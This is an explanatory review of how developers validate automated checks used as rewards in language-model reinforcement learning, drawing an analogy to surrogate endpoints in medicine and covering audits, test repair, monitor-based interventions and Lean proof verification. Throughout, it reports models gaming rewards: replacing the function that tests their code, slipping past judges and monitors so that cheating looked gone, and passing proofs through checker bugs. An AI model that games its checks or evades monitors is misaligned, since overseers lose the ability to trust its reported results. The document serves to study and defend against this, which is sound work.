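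Lee and colleagues then turned Jev's probability into a pass/fail reward with a cutoff of 0.5. Confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in the two runs, which failed the third stage. Both policies scored as safer than the original model on HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have accepted the reward.

Lee and colleagues set only the threshold rule in advance. They drew the other criteria from the same experiments, so the protocol still needs to be tested on new runs. Its third stage compares windows that end when the run ends, so it can reject a finished policy but can't stop training early.

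### Repairing tests and checking the repairs

When an audit finds a wrong attempt that passed, the developer can add a test to reject it. The developer has to run the new test on both a correct solution, where it must pass, and the wrong attempt, where it must fail. Rajan had a language model write 111 such tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some tests imported code from the wrong place, and some asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour.

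Confirming that a repaired test works requires running it, because a model's approval is unreliable. Across four versions of the repair process, execution could settle 61 of the repairs that a model judge had approved, and 30 of those approvals were wrong. In 14 of the 30, the repaired test rejected the reference fix, and in the other 16 it also accepted the wrong patch. In one version, the judge approved repairs to seven of eight tasks, but execution confirmed only one.

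Each version cost less than $6 in model calls. Rajan also found silent faults in the pipeline. In some runs, the tests targeted the wrong patches, and a script for rechecking patches applied only the parts that fit, then ran the tests anyway.

Stricter tests can reduce false positives but add false negatives. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts are correct, and the old tests pass 38 of them along with 12 wrong ones. The new tests pass 30 correct attempts and 3 wrong ones. Precision rises from 76% to 91%, but Youden's J falls from 0.75 to 0.70. A developer who audited only passes would see an improvement and miss the eight additional correct attempts that now fail.

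A test can accept the reference fix and still reject other valid solutions, so running each test on the reference isn't enough. Rajan's new tests for eight DeepSWE tasks rejected 31 of 437 passing patches. Twelve of these were already known to be wrong, but nobody has reviewed the other 19, so the tests may have caught new errors or rejected valid work. Running new tests on several independently written solutions would help. Rajan cites a study in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

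It can still be worthwhile to reject some correct answers in order to accept fewer wrong ones. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, rejecting correct answers in a particular format mostly delayed learning, while exploitable false positives stopped or reversed it.

### Why validation expires

If the audits go well, a developer may begin to accept any training change that raises the pass rate enough, without measuring correctness. Nobody then records whether the accepted changes help. Schultzberg examines this problem in the customer-support example, where live tests continue only for changes with small or moderate effects on the evaluation score. If larger score gains stopped helping customers, the results of the remaining tests could stay the same. Schultzberg proves that any share of the accepted changes, from none to all, could be useless without altering the recorded data.

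The remedy is for the developer to test a random sample of the changes they would otherwise accept on the score alone. Testing only suspicious changes would not show how often the rule fails. Suppose at most 10% of the accepted changes should be useless, but the share has drifted to 30%. If the developer audits 20 accepted changes at random and treats five or more useless ones as an alarm, they would notice the drift 76% of the time. If the share were still 10%, the chance of a false alarm would be about 4%. But in Schultzberg's example only 14% of changes ship without a live test, so auditing a quarter of those would produce 20 audits only after about 570 proposed changes.

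Validation also needs repeating when the judge is updated. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 labelled responses with a new version of Jev for 14 cents, and its verdicts matched the old version's on at least 98% of the items in each dataset. Their protocol also requires new training runs after an update, because agreement on old responses doesn't show what a policy will learn to exploit. Replacing the judge altogether means repeating all four stages.

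### Interventions during training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares ways to stop Qwen3-4B from cheating, using ten runs per setting. In the main environment, the policy could replace the function that tested its code, and on the standard tasks it learned to do so in every run without intervention. When the researchers subtracted reward for attempts flagged by a monitor, the policy still cheated in most runs. The monitor was either a language-model judge or a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

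The monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked in training. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made random errors did as well as or better than real monitors that were equally or more accurate.

Penalty size and task difficulty also mattered. Passing earned 3.0 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3.0, cheating earned 0.8 on average, while an honest policy that solved 35% of tasks earned about 1.25. By the same arithmetic, cheating earns more when an honest policy solves fewer than 20% of tasks. Easier tasks helped even without a monitor, perhaps because a cheating attempt gains little when most honest attempts in its group already pass.

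Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, left the reward unchanged and added two sets of new parameters to the model. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only one set, and other attempts updated both. After training, the researchers deleted the set that flagged attempts had updated. They tested the method on Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, using Qwen3-8B and a monitor that recognised only one of three ways to cheat.

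| Intervention | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, no monitor | Wong and colleagues, coding | 60% of runs learned to cheat, down from 100% |
| Stronger judge, lower threshold for flagging, easier tasks | Wong and colleagues, medical chat | Cheating fell by 23.2 points, with no loss of performance |
| The same three changes | Wong and colleagues, biographies | Cheating fell by 86.2 points |
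| Penalty for flagged attempts | Ward and colleagues, puzzles | The flagged kind of cheating disappeared, but another kind appeared in 26% of attempts |
| Two sets of parameters, one deleted, monitor not used | Ward and colleagues, puzzles | About 22% of attempts cheated |
| Two sets of parameters, one deleted, flagged attempts confined to it | Ward and colleagues, puzzles | Almost no cheating, and a solve rate about 16 points above the starting model's |

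The penalty result shows why these experiments needed a sealed outcome. A developer who looked only at the monitor would have concluded that the policy had stopped cheating.

Ward and colleagues' method is promising, but it included training on separate coding problems with no way to cheat, and the researchers knew exactly what their monitor missed. When only half the puzzles allowed cheating, the method did only about as well as inoculation prompting, in which developers use a prompt that encourages or permits cheating during training, then remove it afterwards. Wong and colleagues studied only one small model and known loopholes, and they conclude that no method fully removed cheating without somewhat reducing performance.

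Developers can also remove cheating from the worked examples before reinforcement learning. Keeping only examples that pass the check leaves in the successful cheats. Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating in sets of 2,000 examples. Qwen2.5-3B later cheated on about 19% of puzzles when 5% of the examples contained cheating, and on roughly half when 10% or 20% did.

### The confirming measure is a surrogate too

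Hidden tests, judges and human reviewers all make mistakes, so using them to confirm a check may only replace one surrogate with another. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, show how two flawed measures can appear to confirm each other. They used the first 50 characters of two models' responses to score how likely the models were to disagree about refusing a request. When a keyword rule labeled the pairs using the same 50 characters, the score ranked them almost perfectly (0.985, where 0.5 is chance). When a judge labeled them using the complete responses, the result fell to 0.592. One model often opened with "Here's a thinking process" and then refused, which caused errors in both the score and the keyword rule.

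Weon and Kang found that the size of that gap depends on how refusals are labeled, but they saw the same pattern in a more controlled test of factual answers. A second test suite can have the same problem if the same model wrote both suites and misread the task in the same way each time.

Human labels are not always decisive either. In Lee and colleagues' audit, people reviewed responses that Jev had confidently passed but the main reference judge had flagged, and judged only 13.3% of them harmful. The two annotators agreed only weakly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.21), and they never agreed that a response Jev had confidently passed was harmful. Borderline cases like these may have no settled answer for a measure to confirm.

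A confirming measure can be useful even if it makes errors. Suppose an auditor accepts 90% of correct passes and 20% of wrong ones. If 90% of passes are correct, the auditor accepts 83% of all passes, and if only 60% are correct, it accepts 62%. As long as the auditor's error rates stay fixed, the developer can see the decline in precision and work out its size. This fails if the policy learns to cheat in a way that also fools the auditor. Wong and colleagues found that policies could learn to get past the judge used in training, and that other judges then missed much of the same cheating.

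The confirming measure should rely on different evidence from the check. If the reward comes from a judge that reads code, the developer can run the code. If it comes from tests, a person can compare the program with what its author wanted. It also helps to save the model's attempts, because a developer who later finds a flaw in the confirming measure can score them again with a better one. Weon and Kang could apply their full test to only three of 11 outside datasets, and none of the studies they sampled on routing requests between models had released the responses the test requires.

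## The argument from drugs to training runs, premise by premise

Auditing a check throughout training costs money and slows the work, so developers need a reason to do it. The record of surrogate endpoints in medicine supplies one, in an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A pass stands to correctness as a surrogate endpoint stands to a clinical outcome.
2. Surrogates that investigators chose because they correlate with the outcome often fail when the treatment is new.
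3. Training pushes on a check more directly than a drug pushes on a biomarker.
4. Developers should therefore presume that a check is unproven until they have validated it under training.

Each premise holds better for some checks than for others.

### Proof checkers and faithful statements

The hardest case for the first premise is a check that seems to leave no gap between passing and being correct, such as the one in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of each proof.

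On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Two tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had vetted that statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof was released, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.

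Many Lean statements have had no such scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The faulty version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Even a perfect proof of the real theorem would therefore not prove it.

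A statement can also be true but too weak. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its AI-generated results in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. For some theorems, even reading the statement takes a lot of work. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

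*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looks for such errors in five benchmarks for AI provers. Its automated tools produced 4,833 findings in about 10,000 problems, but this is not an error rate, because the totals count seven versions of one benchmark separately and a single problem can trigger several findings. Most findings are only warnings, for example about a division where the divisor might be zero. (Lean defines 2/0 as 0, so a carelessly written formula can mean something unintended without causing an error.) The tools produced a machine-checkable certificate of a defect in 398 cases, 208 of them in ProverBench.

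The defects can make scores too low or too high. Two AI provers solved none of 20 problems with certified defects. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three of them and the other solved two. Another AI system solved problem 124 on a list of Paul Erdős's problems because the Lean version was weaker than what Erdős had meant to ask. In training, an unprovable statement mostly wastes attempts. A weak statement does more damage because it rewards the policy for proving the wrong theorem.

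The gap also depends on what the developer wants to know. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof it was meant to verify. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but if the true endpoint is whether the written proof is sound, passing Lean's check is not enough to show that.

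The first premise therefore holds even for proof checkers, but nearly all the doubt is about the statement being proved rather than the attempted proof. The statement exists before the policy writes anything, so an expert can review it once and training cannot change it. This protection is missing when a language model translates thousands of problems into Lean without expert review, or translates the policy's own answers.

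Imperfect translation can still be good enough. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that takes the policy's most common answer to a problem, translates it into Lean and tries to prove it. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, yet the policies trained with it did about as well as policies trained with the answer key. One averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for one trained with the answer key.

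### Whether famous failures misstate the base rate

Encainide and flecainide, the heart drugs that more than doubled the death rate, are famous because their failure was extreme. Most failures of surrogates were milder. About half of the accelerated cancer approvals with a known result led to longer survival, and most of the rest showed no gain, which is different from proof of harm.

These counts also leave out every drug that failed on its surrogate, since regulators had no reason to approve it. They resemble the precision of a pass because they measure how often a drug that improved the surrogate helped patients, but not how many useful drugs the surrogate would have rejected. "Often fail" is therefore fair if it means that the expected benefit often does not appear, but misleading if it suggests that most such drugs do harm.

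Nobody has a base rate for training runs either. Gupta and Joshi tabulate 16 studies of policies trained on checks with errors, and in eight of them at least one policy collapsed. But in five of those eight, the researchers had planted the errors or given the policy a way to overwrite its own tests. The other three used learned judges or scoring models. Where errors arose naturally in answer matchers, test suites or other rule-based checks, the results ranged from no measurable loss to a plateau.

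The pattern suggests that learned judges deserve more suspicion than ordinary tests, but 16 studies are too few to estimate how much more. Researchers design such experiments to find failures, so these studies are not a random sample of training runs. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the results may also reflect behavior specific to that model family.

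### How a training run differs from a drug trial

The contrast is weaker if we compare training with the drug industry instead of a single drug. Companies screen many compounds, drop those that don't move the biomarker, and modify the promising ones. Like training, this process favours candidates that move the biomarker without helping patients. But training applies far more selection. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million scored attempts, and each round of selection builds on the last. If a trick starts in one attempt in 10,000 and doubles its share every 20 steps, it reaches half of all attempts in about 250 steps.

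More direct pressure does not always make failure more likely. If a check's errors are random, the policy cannot learn to trigger them, and the pressure mostly favours correct work.

Mistakes in training are also much easier to undo. Stopping the trial of encainide and flecainide could not bring back the patients who had died. A developer who finds that a policy has learned to cheat can go back to an earlier copy of the weights, repair the check and start again. The developer can also inspect every attempt and repeat the run.

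Being able to start again reduces the harm from relying on an unproven check, but only if someone notices the error before people use the model and before the policy's attempts become training data for another model. Even a small share of cheating in worked examples can lead later policies to cheat. Direct pressure makes failure more likely, while the ability to start again makes it less harmful, so the third premise alone doesn't establish that training on a surrogate is more dangerous than approving a drug on one.

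### A theorem about unhackable rewards

A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), published before RLVR became popular, seems to make the conclusion unavoidable. The paper calls a substitute reward "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the owner values all three equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in the choice of rooms can raise it while lowering the value to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it is higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

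The first of these rewards becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. If the robot always cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 on the substitute reward and 1 on the owner's true reward. If it instead cleans only the attic, and only half the time, it averages 0.5 on both, so the substitute reward rises while the true reward falls. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can vary freely enough, an unhackable reward must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score.

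A comparison of two policies shows why. The first passes 70% of the time and is correct 40% of the time. The second is a mixture that uses a perfect policy on 55% of attempts and one that always fails and is always wrong on the other 45%, so it passes 55% of the time and is correct 55% of the time. Replacing the mixture with the first policy raises the pass rate by 15 points and lowers correctness by 15 points. Purely random errors at fixed rates are an exception when Youden's J is positive, because the pass rate then ranks policies exactly as correctness does.

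Skalse and colleagues also proved that a useful unhackable reward always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition that rules out a degenerate case, and proves the impossibility result again by a more general method. The impossibility result doesn't strictly cover a language model, which has far fewer weights than there are possible texts and so can't vary its behaviour freely in every situation. Its reward may still be hackable, because only some restricted sets of policies allow unhackable rewards.

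The bigger limitation is that the theorem proves only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will make it. No developer would start from the mixture in the example. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite experiments with deliberately imperfect rewards in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict definition, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). A reward that correlates with the true reward is hackable if fully optimising it produces a worse policy than a reference policy, such as the policy before training. A check is therefore not hackable if fully optimising it takes that policy from 40% correct to 86%, even if a better check could have taken it to 95%.

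### The case against patching

Developers usually repair a check after they discover a way to fool it. One argument holds that this approach must eventually fail. Each repair removes one unintended solution that earns reward and leaves the rest. Longer tasks have more of these solutions, and stronger policies find them more easily, while the number of people writing repairs grows slowly. Models can help find and repair flaws, but the information they need about which behaviour the developer would reject ultimately comes from people, who can judge only a limited number of cases.

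Li and colleagues, whose policies had learned to submit empty answers, then tried to repair the judge by training it to reject the responses that had fooled it. The results that Gupta and Joshi report support both sides. The mean number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a fresh search found new responses that fooled the repaired judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

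Lean's recent history is the best evidence against the claim that patching must fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the "disproof" exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report, but AI models were becoming very good at finding such bugs, so fixing them one at a time was not a lasting solution.

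The developers then built a checker called con-leche, together with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) credits Anthropic's Claude models with writing both under heavy human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself, but it assumes that standard set theory is consistent. The compiler could still introduce a bug, so the developers also made a version in a second programming language. The Riemann proof passed both versions.

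Models may exploit bugs without anyone asking them to. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone told it to. However, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was trained by reinforcement learning, that had passed because of a bug outside the kernel. The model may have run into the bug by accident, but this makes little difference in training because a pass earns the same reward either way.

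A check also doesn't have to be perfect if doing the task properly earns more reward than cheating. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which tightening the graders for tool-using agents cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. The claim that patching must fail assumes unlimited optimisation, but a developer can stop a run when audits show that correctness has stopped rising.

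These replies are weakest when the problem is defining what the developer wants. It was possible to prove con-leche sound because logic defines exactly what a valid proof is. No such definition exists for a good medical answer or for a patch that a project's maintainers would accept, so developers who write checks for these still depend on people to notice what the checks leave out.

### Whether the conclusion follows

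The case for presuming a check unproven holds even if most checks work. If an audit costs 2% as much as a training run, and an undetected flaw would waste the whole run, the audit pays for itself when it has more than a 2% chance of catching such a flaw in time. If releasing the flawed model would cost ten times as much as the run, that threshold falls to 0.2%.

But developers can validate the policy instead of the check. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Drug regulators can rarely do the equivalent, because they use surrogates when the true outcome takes years to appear. A developer can often label a sample of the finished policy's attempts within days. If the labels are good, the developer can tell whether the policy is good enough to use, even if nobody has validated the check.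 However, a failure discovered at the end wastes more computing than one discovered early.

The conclusion is also too strong when the check is a verified proof checker and experts have vetted the statement to be proved. Training can change how the policy looks for a proof, but it cannot change what the statement means or make an invalid proof valid.
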